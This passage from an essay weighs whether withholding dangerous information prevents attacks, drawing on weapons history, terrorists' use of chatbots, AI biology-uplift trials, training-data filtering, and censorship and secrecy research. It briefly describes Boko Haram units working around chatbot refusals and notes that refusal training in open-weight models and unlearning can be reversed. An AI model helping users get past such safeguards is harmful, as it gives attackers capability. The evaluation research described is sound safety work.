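MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die with the last designers, and their successors would have to reinvent part of it even with all the documents. Reinvention would still be easier than the original invention, because people would know that the weapons work. The argument is stronger for compact modern warheads than for a crude bomb, as the Nth Country Experiment suggests, though its physicists never had to build their design.

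Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view of biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), after interviewing scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received written procedures for an anthrax weapon developed at another Soviet site, but still needed specialists from other sites and several years of work to produce it. She thinks organisation explains much of the difference between the two programmes. The Americans let people with different skills work closely together, while Soviet secrecy kept institutes apart and made it harder for them to learn from each other.

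If she is right, a ban on biological weapons can slow a programme down just by forcing it to hide, even if every relevant paper remains public. But her evidence comes from governments that wanted large quantities of a reliable weapon. A terrorist might settle for a much cruder one, which would take less skill to make.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best test of what a private group can do with published science. It had plenty of money, scientists among its members and its own buildings for them to work in, and the police mostly left it alone. In the early 1990s it used the open literature to try to make biological and chemical weapons.

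The biological work failed. Members released what they thought was botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, but neither is known to have killed anyone. Scientists later found that the anthrax matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people.

The cult had more success with chemistry. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Even so, it got much less than it had paid for. The factory it had built to make sarin by the tonne never worked as planned, and the cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

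Aum had the library, money and laboratories for both its chemical and biological projects, so a lack of written information probably wasn't what held back its work in biology. A lack of relevant skill is a better explanation, since the cult's leading chemist had trained in a field close to the task, whereas its leading biologist had studied viruses and was working with bacteria. Poor management also contributed, because the leader kept changing his priorities and few members dared to bring him bad news. A better-run group might have succeeded.

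Aum's biologists did lack information in another sense, though. They apparently never realised that their anthrax was harmless. A competent expert who looked at their results could have told them so, and might have helped a great deal by explaining the problem, whereas another textbook would have been little use. Much of the current worry about AI is that it could give this kind of help.

### The al-Qaeda memorandum

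The main evidence that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme is a 1999 memorandum that a journalist later found on a computer from Kabul. Its author, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was an ally of Osama bin Laden and later succeeded him as leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them.

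This is unusually direct evidence that attention can be hazardous, because the attacker himself explained where the idea came from. But it is one man's explanation, in a document meant to persuade a colleague. Al-Qaeda could also have got the idea from worldwide news coverage of Aum's subway attack four years earlier.

Al-Qaeda invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological weapons and may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never shown a serious operational capability, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

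The warnings had made biological weapons sound easier than they were, so some of the danger came from exaggeration rather than from true information. Officials could have reduced that part of the risk by describing the difficulties more accurately, without hiding anything.

### Attackers who used chatbots

In recent years, most terrorists in Europe have not needed much technical information. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) records 45 attacks in the EU in 2025. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups who used relatively simple methods.

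Some attackers now consult AI anyway. In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. That number would probably rise even if chatbots gave attackers no advantage, because people are using them more in general, so the details of each case matter more than the count.

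On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck blew up. Police told Fortune (2025) that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the answers were already public on the Internet. An academic who studies new technology agreed that Livelsberger could have found them elsewhere.

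He probably would have found them, since he had military training and could use a search engine. But the availability of information doesn't show that a particular person would have found, understood and trusted it. For someone with less experience, a chatbot that answers follow-up questions could help even if every sentence it produces is already online.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. Records from an AI chat application show that he researched how to make powerful explosions that January, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that an associate, Daniel Park, sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor and later paid for another 90 pounds. Park also stayed with him for two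 weeks, during which they ran "experiments" in a garage.

Park died in custody that June, so no court tested the allegations. If they are true, Bartkus had a supplier, a partner, a workshop and several months, as well as a chatbot. The chatbot may have saved him time or corrected a mistake, but the public record doesn't show what answers he got from it or whether he would have failed without it. Limiting sales of the material would probably have had a better chance of stopping him than limiting what he could read.

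Other attacks required no technical knowledge. A pupil who stabbed schoolmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in 2025 had written his manifesto with ChatGPT, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Boko Haram

The best evidence that AI helps a violent group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both of its main factions used chatbots to identify and troubleshoot captured weapons, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Some said that AI advice had made their explosives more powerful. Another said it had taught them to send 20 fighters where they would once have sent 200.

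These fighters already had explosives, weapons and years of combat experience. AI was useful to them as a source of advice that could answer questions about their particular problem. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he is right, AI replaced some of the dangerous practice that Kenney thought militants couldn't avoid.

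The group's commanders learned to use AI in person from foreign jihadists, not from a manual. The trainers came to its camps with laptops, and one session had 30 to 50 people. The factions then set up special units to question the chatbots, and most ordinary fighters had no direct access. When a chatbot refused to help, trained users looked for ways around the refusal or asked their trainers. Refusals may therefore have done more to stop isolated users than members of an organised group.

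Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Former members may credit AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. It is also hard to tell which generation of chatbots they used, because Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023–2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026.

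### How fast the barriers are falling

Aum failed more than 30 years ago, and the skills it lacked have since become easier to buy or replace. Companies sell kits for laboratory steps that once took training, and contract laboratories will do some of the work. Brent and McKelvey argue in a 2025 RAND paper that nobody should still rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. They describe tacit knowledge as a set of separate abilities, and say AI models can give written guidance on many of them. They think models available in late 2024 could already give meaningful help, and that developers' safety tests underestimate the risk.

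Their strongest argument is that a patient tutor can supply the details that experts often leave out of a paper because they seem obvious or take too long to explain. Breivik learned such details slowly and alone, but someone like him could now ask a tutor for them.

It is harder to accept their claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. Errors in biological work can also be harder to detect. Someone who tests an explosive finds out at once whether it works, while Aum's biologists could handle a harmless strain for months without noticing. A model can suggest checks, but the user still has to do them properly and describe the results correctly. Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion about the models on conversations with them, which don't show whether a novice could carry out a procedure that a model explains well.

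The West Point article is more sceptical. It argues that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities, and that making a workable chemical, biological or radiological weapon still takes a lot of skill. Terrorists usually prefer cheap, reliable tools. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made bomb timers from a Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out.

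That describes most terrorists well but is a poor guide to the rare group that wants a pandemic. Aum spent heavily on exotic weapons when simpler ones were available, and some of the former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons. The article also predates Juelich's study, which gives more reason to think AI can improve a group's operations.

Both sides accept that lack of skill has been a barrier for attackers and that AI can lower it. They disagree about how much AI has already lowered it, and old cases can't settle that because those attackers had no AI to teach them. Randomised laboratory trials can test this more directly.

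The answer also affects how much a restriction can achieve. As long as most would-be attackers lack skill, withholding a document prevents few attacks, because most would fail even with it. If kits, services and AI tutors supply the skill, more people will lack only the information, and keeping it from them will prevent more harm. But an AI tutor that can teach the skill can probably supply the information too, so governments and developers would have to restrict access to both the tutor and the document.

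## Controlled experiments with and without the information

Researchers have run controlled experiments in biology and with stories about suicide, and similar tests on AI models that never learned certain dangerous facts. The oldest relevant experiment, on nuclear weapons, had only one group, which worked without access to secret information.

### Designing a bomb from public sources

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and officials worried about an unknown "Nth" country that might be next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined the Nth Country Experiment in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons.

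According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use any open publication and ask for unclassified technical help, including computing. Their design had to produce a "militarily significant" explosion. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because a surprised expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. They worked part-time and finished in about three years.

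Whether the design would have worked is disputed. Officials have blacked out most of the report, including its main conclusions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a critique in the report by two reviewers, who thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The laboratory's own calculations, made with computer programs the physicists didn't have, gave different results from theirs. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence of success. The closest thing to evidence was that Dobson remembered, decades later, a senior colleague telling him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

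Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who had edited the report, told officials in a briefing that the experiment was a success. The State Department called the design workable in an announcement. Frank was not neutral, because his laboratory had run the experiment, but he had the expertise to judge whether a design would work.

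If he was right, a few good physicists could make up for the lack of secret design information in about three years. Those years would seldom delay a country much, because it could work on the design while building the plants to produce the bomb's material, and secrecy would delay the programme only if the design took longer than the plants. According to the report's estimates, the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

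The physicists never had to obtain the material, manufacture a part or test anything. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But they picked the harder of two basic types of bomb because they found it more interesting, so a country that chose the easier one might have needed less time.

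The experiment also provides little evidence about whether secrecy worked in the 1940s. By 1964 the physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on almost 20 years of publications on related physics and engineering. No second team worked with access to the secrets, so we don't know how much time the secrets would have saved. The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications the physicists consulted, although the publications themselves were all public. This makes some sense, because a list of the useful ones would shorten another reader's search.

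### What an internet-only group measures

Trials of AI in biology usually compare people who have an AI model and the internet with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's reason for this choice is that the usefulness of AI should be compared with the "most easily accessible alternative". The difference between the groups is therefore the model's uplift over what anyone can already look up.

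This makes a null result easy to misread. If both groups do equally well, the information may still have been essential. The result shows only that they didn't need the model to get it, so restricting the model wouldn't have kept it from them. If both groups fail, they may have lacked something that neither source could provide, or the model may have been too weak to provide what they needed.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial of this kind, run by RAND. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. Expert graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, and all the plans had serious flaws. The models sometimes refused to help, so the trial partly measured their safeguards. It is now mainly of historical interest,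 because the models date from 2023 and the teams didn't have to carry out their plans.

By early 2025 models did much better on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account by a senior researcher on the next major trial. He reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

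### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, participants worked alone with harmless material on five tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models.

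The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what a group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

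The models made no detectable difference, but the trial was a weak test because so few people in either group succeeded. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the share from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly reducing or greatly increasing the success rate.

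Results for the separate tasks look slightly better for the models. In the AI group, 68.8% learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite significant (P = 0.059), but it became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions (P = 0.025). However, both P values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit and so reach significance more easily, and this was one of several tasks.

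Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These results suggest that the AI models helped novices get started and get further, but not enough for more of them to finish in eight weeks.

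Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. During the study, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to describe in writing.

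An earlier pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten participants and was also inconclusive.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the Boston participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found a problem with interpreting the Boston result as proof that written advice can't replace tacit knowledge. They concentrated on the only task in which the AI group had finished behind the internet group. In that task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand.

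Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the 12 successes were 41% of those who could have succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, even though the planning could be done entirely on a computer. The original coding made manual skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

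If a better adviser had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, correct advice might have made a considerable difference on this task, though not necessarily on the whole sequence.

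Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Testing a new model's answers is much cheaper than repeating an eight-week trial, but it can't show whether a novice would follow the answers correctly.

### Why a null result ages quickly

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, when some of the models were already out of date. GPT-5 had come out while the trial was still running. A null result for one generation of models does not rule out an effect from the next, especially when wrong answers caused many of the failures. People also get better at using AI, and developers can connect models to laboratory software and equipment.

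Tests on a computer already show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was just over 17% for novices with AI models and about 5% for those with only the internet, a difference of roughly 3.4 times. The paper describes the novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

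The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was also small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written and multiple-choice tests. Perhaps most worrying, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so those novices could improve a lot just by learning when to trust the model. About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards.

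The one test set where AI didn't help was a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search, which is where AI would have helped most. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other test sets may have come from finding the right information. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, and the models sometimes refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence.

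Newer models have also improved the plans of people who know some biology. Anthropic ran two planning trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's evaluations, virology participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical failures would still not work. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its later model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment was based on several kinds of evidence and concerned people with more money and skill than the Boston volunteers.

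The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices could miss the group AI helps most. These trials are still useful for estimating how many more people AI could enable to do dangerous work, since novices vastly outnumber trained biologists.

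The internet-only comparison is also becoming outdated. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their control group free of AI, and few people outside a trial now search that way. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that made this comparison. Novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They did not know which model they had. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work, and Reflection was still in the early stages of its laboratory trials.

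If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small difference from earlier models while the total uplift over the internet keeps growing. Evaluators need the comparison with earlier models to judge a single release, and the comparison with the internet to judge how far the danger has risen.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers can also try to make a model less useful to an attacker by filtering its training data, which changes what the model learns.

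The developer first decides which knowledge is dangerous. A fast keyword search then finds training documents that might contain it, and a second AI model, trained on examples, selects which of those to remove. The developer trains the main model on the remaining documents. Finally, researchers test whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, whether it has lost anything useful, and how easily someone could put the knowledge back.

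This last test matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and someone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers that also helped fund the Boston trial, warns that people may be able to reverse unlearning fairly easily.

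In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues directly tested the effect of filtering text about biological threats out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on ordinary data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). The filtered models did little better than chance on questions used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, but about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

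The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on biological-threat text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. An attacker would therefore need a large collection of relevant text and some skill in training models, and someone who already has both may need the model's help less.

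But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who can't find the right document themselves, because anyone who can find it can give it to the model and ask for help.

The models were also small. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data. It also says that it is hard to remove everything dangerous without losing knowledge that helps with vaccines and the study of disease. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects, but a loss in related subjects would matter more to a virologist.

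A commercial example shows a much smaller effect. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

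The two results probably differ largely because the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specialised facts, which a model can hardly know if it never read about them. Hacking relies heavily on programming and on finding mistakes in code, and Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary programmers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differed greatly in size and one developer may have filtered more thoroughly than the other.

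Outsiders may also be able to rebuild a tool that its developer has withheld. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects the agents to get better at this. If they do, withholding a tool will delay outsiders for less time, even if nobody steals or leaks it.

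### Stories about suicide and recovery

Experiments with suicide-related stories have not measured the effect of technical information, because the stories contained none. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined eight randomised trials, six from Austria and two from Australia, with 2,350 participants in total. The treatment groups read or watched stories about getting through a suicidal crisis, while the control groups got similar material on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination or a local building project.

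The main analysis covered people with some vulnerability to suicide, which usually meant above-average suicidal thoughts at the start. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores normally vary. For suicidal thoughts, a negative number means the stories helped.

| Participants | Storyteller | Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
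|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | Someone who had recovered | Suicidal thoughts | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| Everyone | Someone who had recovered | Suicidal thoughts | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Vulnerable people | Anyone, including doctors and peers | Suicidal thoughts | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |
| Vulnerable people | Someone who had recovered | Willingness to seek help | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43) |

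A difference of 0.22 is small. It would put about 59% of the people who got the recovery story below the control group's average for suicidal thoughts, instead of 50%. Printing such a story could still be worthwhile for a newspaper with a million readers, since it costs almost nothing.

The benefit is clear only in the first row. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had originally planned to compare participants by vulnerability, and decided after registering the study to make vulnerable people the main analysis. That was reasonable, because prevention is meant for them. But vulnerable people made up half of the participants in the second row, so the first two results together imply no benefit for the other half, and possibly a slight increase in suicidal thoughts. An increase that small could easily be due to chance.

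The outcome is also only distantly related to deaths. Four trials measured it immediately after the story, and no trial followed people for more than four weeks. Most used questionnaires about reasons for living or confidence in coping, which are related to suicidal thoughts but don't measure them directly. Some of the reviewers had run the original trials, though two independent researchers judged the risk of bias.

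These trials give better evidence of cause than the population studies of the Papageno effect, because participants were randomly assigned to see the stories or not. But they tested adding a hopeful story, whereas restriction means removing a harmful detail. A direct test would show some people an account that describes the method and others the same account without the description, which would be hard to justify with people at risk. The trials therefore give some experimental support to the advice to publish recovery stories, but not to the advice to leave out the method.

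### Missing facts and missing skill

The Livermore physicists and the Boston novices both had a large amount of public information, but only the physicists had the training to make good use of it. They could recognise useful papers, combine them and check their own calculations. Many of the novices could not tell that a model had given them the wrong plan. A correct answer from a better model would have been enough to get them past that step, so their lack of judgment was partly a lack of information.

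This makes it less useful to divide knowledge into facts that people can write down and skills that they can't. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) instead rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, learn to follow a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose a new kind of failure in years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

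The Boston trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells within eight weeks, though this was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people completed the core sequence, even though the researchers had made it easier than a real project by supplying a working laboratory and dividing the work into separate tasks. Jia and colleagues cite students as evidence that basic skills are common, but many of those students learned from teachers, with help from classmates, and someone working in secret would have neither.

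Even a large increase in laboratory success would not raise the number of attacks by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion about a hypothetical result, but it is reasonable to expect outbreaks to rise less than laboratory success, because most people who could learn the skills don't want to hurt anyone and some who do would still lack materials or money.

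## The costs of restriction and the objections to it

Restrictions can do harm as well as prevent it. A ban may draw attention to what it bans, and secrecy that keeps a design from an enemy can also hide mistakes from the public. Many people also object on principle to anyone deciding what adults may read, even when the decision would save lives.

### When a ban attracts attention

The Streisand effect is an increase in interest in information caused by an attempt to suppress it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house, one of thousands he had taken to document the Californian coast. People had downloaded the picture only six times before the lawsuit, including twice by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site that hosted it over the next month.

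Such stories are weak evidence that censorship fails, because people seldom hear about the attempts that succeed. Library records are better evidence. According to George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025), Sabari Rajan Karmegam used data from 38 American states and found that loans of the 25 most-banned books rose by 12% compared with similar books that nobody had banned. Loans rose even in states without bans. But the borrowers weren't necessarily the schoolchildren the bans were meant for, so a ban could have raised a book's total readership and still have kept it from some of those children.

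A restriction can also backfire without making anyone curious, by leading people to adopt tools that evade it. On 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. Those who kept posting needed a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

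The same tools gave people access to everything else the government had blocked. On the day of the block, new accounts in China on Twitter, which had been blocked since 2009, jumped by more than 600%. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also rose sharply. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The protests don't explain the increase well, because Twitter use did not jump when they began, and it did not jump in Hong Kong itself. Some of the effect lasted for years. Among the Twitter users who discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week before it.

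In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) describe an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom got 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half of these students never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Other students got the tools and four months of encouragement, first through newsletters and then through news quizzes with small prizes. They kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped, and Chen and Yang report that about 23% of the newly exposed students eventually paid to keep their access.

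These results are compatible because the people were in different situations. Most of the students had never read foreign news and did not miss it, so a small inconvenience had been enough to keep them away, and removing it changed little. The Instagram users suddenly lost something they used every day, had no good substitute and ran little risk of punishment for getting round the block. Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that internet users are mostly impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read. Obvious censorship has a different effect because it signals that there is something worth finding.

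Neither study dealt with dangerous information, but the distinction probably carries over. A newspaper that leaves out a detail inconveniences nobody, and its readers don't know the detail is missing. Blocking a suicide forum that has regular members is more like blocking Instagram, because the members are used to visiting it and have friends there. The gateway effect also suggests a drawback that an evaluation of a single block would miss. Someone who installs a VPN to reach a blocked entertainment site can then reach the forum too.

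Restrictions therefore seem to work best when hardly anyone notices them. That is awkward, because people can't challenge a restriction they don't know about.

### Why officials classify too much

Many officials agree with critics that governments keep too much secret. In 1997 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that about three million government employees and contractors could classify information. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation in which citizens can't see what the government has regulated. It argued that keeping fewer secrets would better protect the important ones, because people stop respecting a classification marking when they see it on everything.

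The number of secret documents can rise while the number of new secrets falls. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reports 39,240 original classification decisions for the 2016 fiscal year, 27% fewer than the year before. Decisions that copied an existing marking rose 5%, to 55.2 million. Many of those may have been trivial, since an email reply that quotes a secret is itself a classified document.

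Classification cost the government more than $18.3 billion in the 2017 fiscal year and its contractors another $1.5 billion, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). The government's spending on classification had almost doubled since 2009. These figures cover all secrets, necessary and unnecessary. Halving the number of secrets would not halve the cost, because an agency needs guards, safes and secure computers to protect even a few.

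More recent figures are too erratic to show a trend. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office can't tell whether spending really varied that much or agencies changed how they counted it, which makes it hard for the government to judge whether its secrecy is worth the money.

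Estimates of how much classified material is needlessly secret are mostly guesses by people who have read a lot of it. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that it might be half. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. A government appeals panel has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on, but people presumably appeal over documents that look harmless, so the panel's record can't be applied to the rest.

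Ordinary incentives can lead officials to overclassify. An official who leaves a document open risks blame if it later helps an enemy, whereas one who classifies it needlessly will probably face no consequences. The 9/11 Commission likewise reported that officials risked punishment for sharing information but not for withholding it, and that nobody bore the long-term consequences of overclassifying. Written classification guides are supposed to correct for this but often don't. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of them in 2024 and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgment, and a cautious user in doubt will choose the higher marking.

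Some officials also have something to hide. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers would endanger the country by printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that in his experience the people who classified documents worried mainly about embarrassment.

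These objections support keeping fewer secrets rather than none. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of government secrecy for decades, acknowledges that everyone agrees officials are right to withhold some classified technical data. Detailed weapon designs are the obvious example, and they are a small part of what the classification system protects.

### Hidden mistakes and uninformed defenders

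In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for negligence. They asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying it would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment on board. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect details of how the aircraft worked. Even if it did, the secrecy also protected the Air Force from a negligence claim.

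Nuclear secrecy hid serious harm to people, including information that would not have helped anyone build a bomb. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history, recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission glossed over the harm that radiation and nuclear waste did to Pacific Islanders and to native communities in the American Southwest. The commission also suppressed documents about doctors who had injected patients with plutonium to study its effects.

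Secrecy kept even the people responsible for supervising nuclear weapons from doing their job. In 1951, members of the congressional committee that oversaw the weapons wanted to know how many there were, of what kinds, and where. They had a legal right to this information and the highest clearances. The defense secretary had refused an earlier request, saying that disclosure would endanger the country.

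The rule against classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes is hard to enforce, because most people who might notice a violation are not allowed to read the classified documents.

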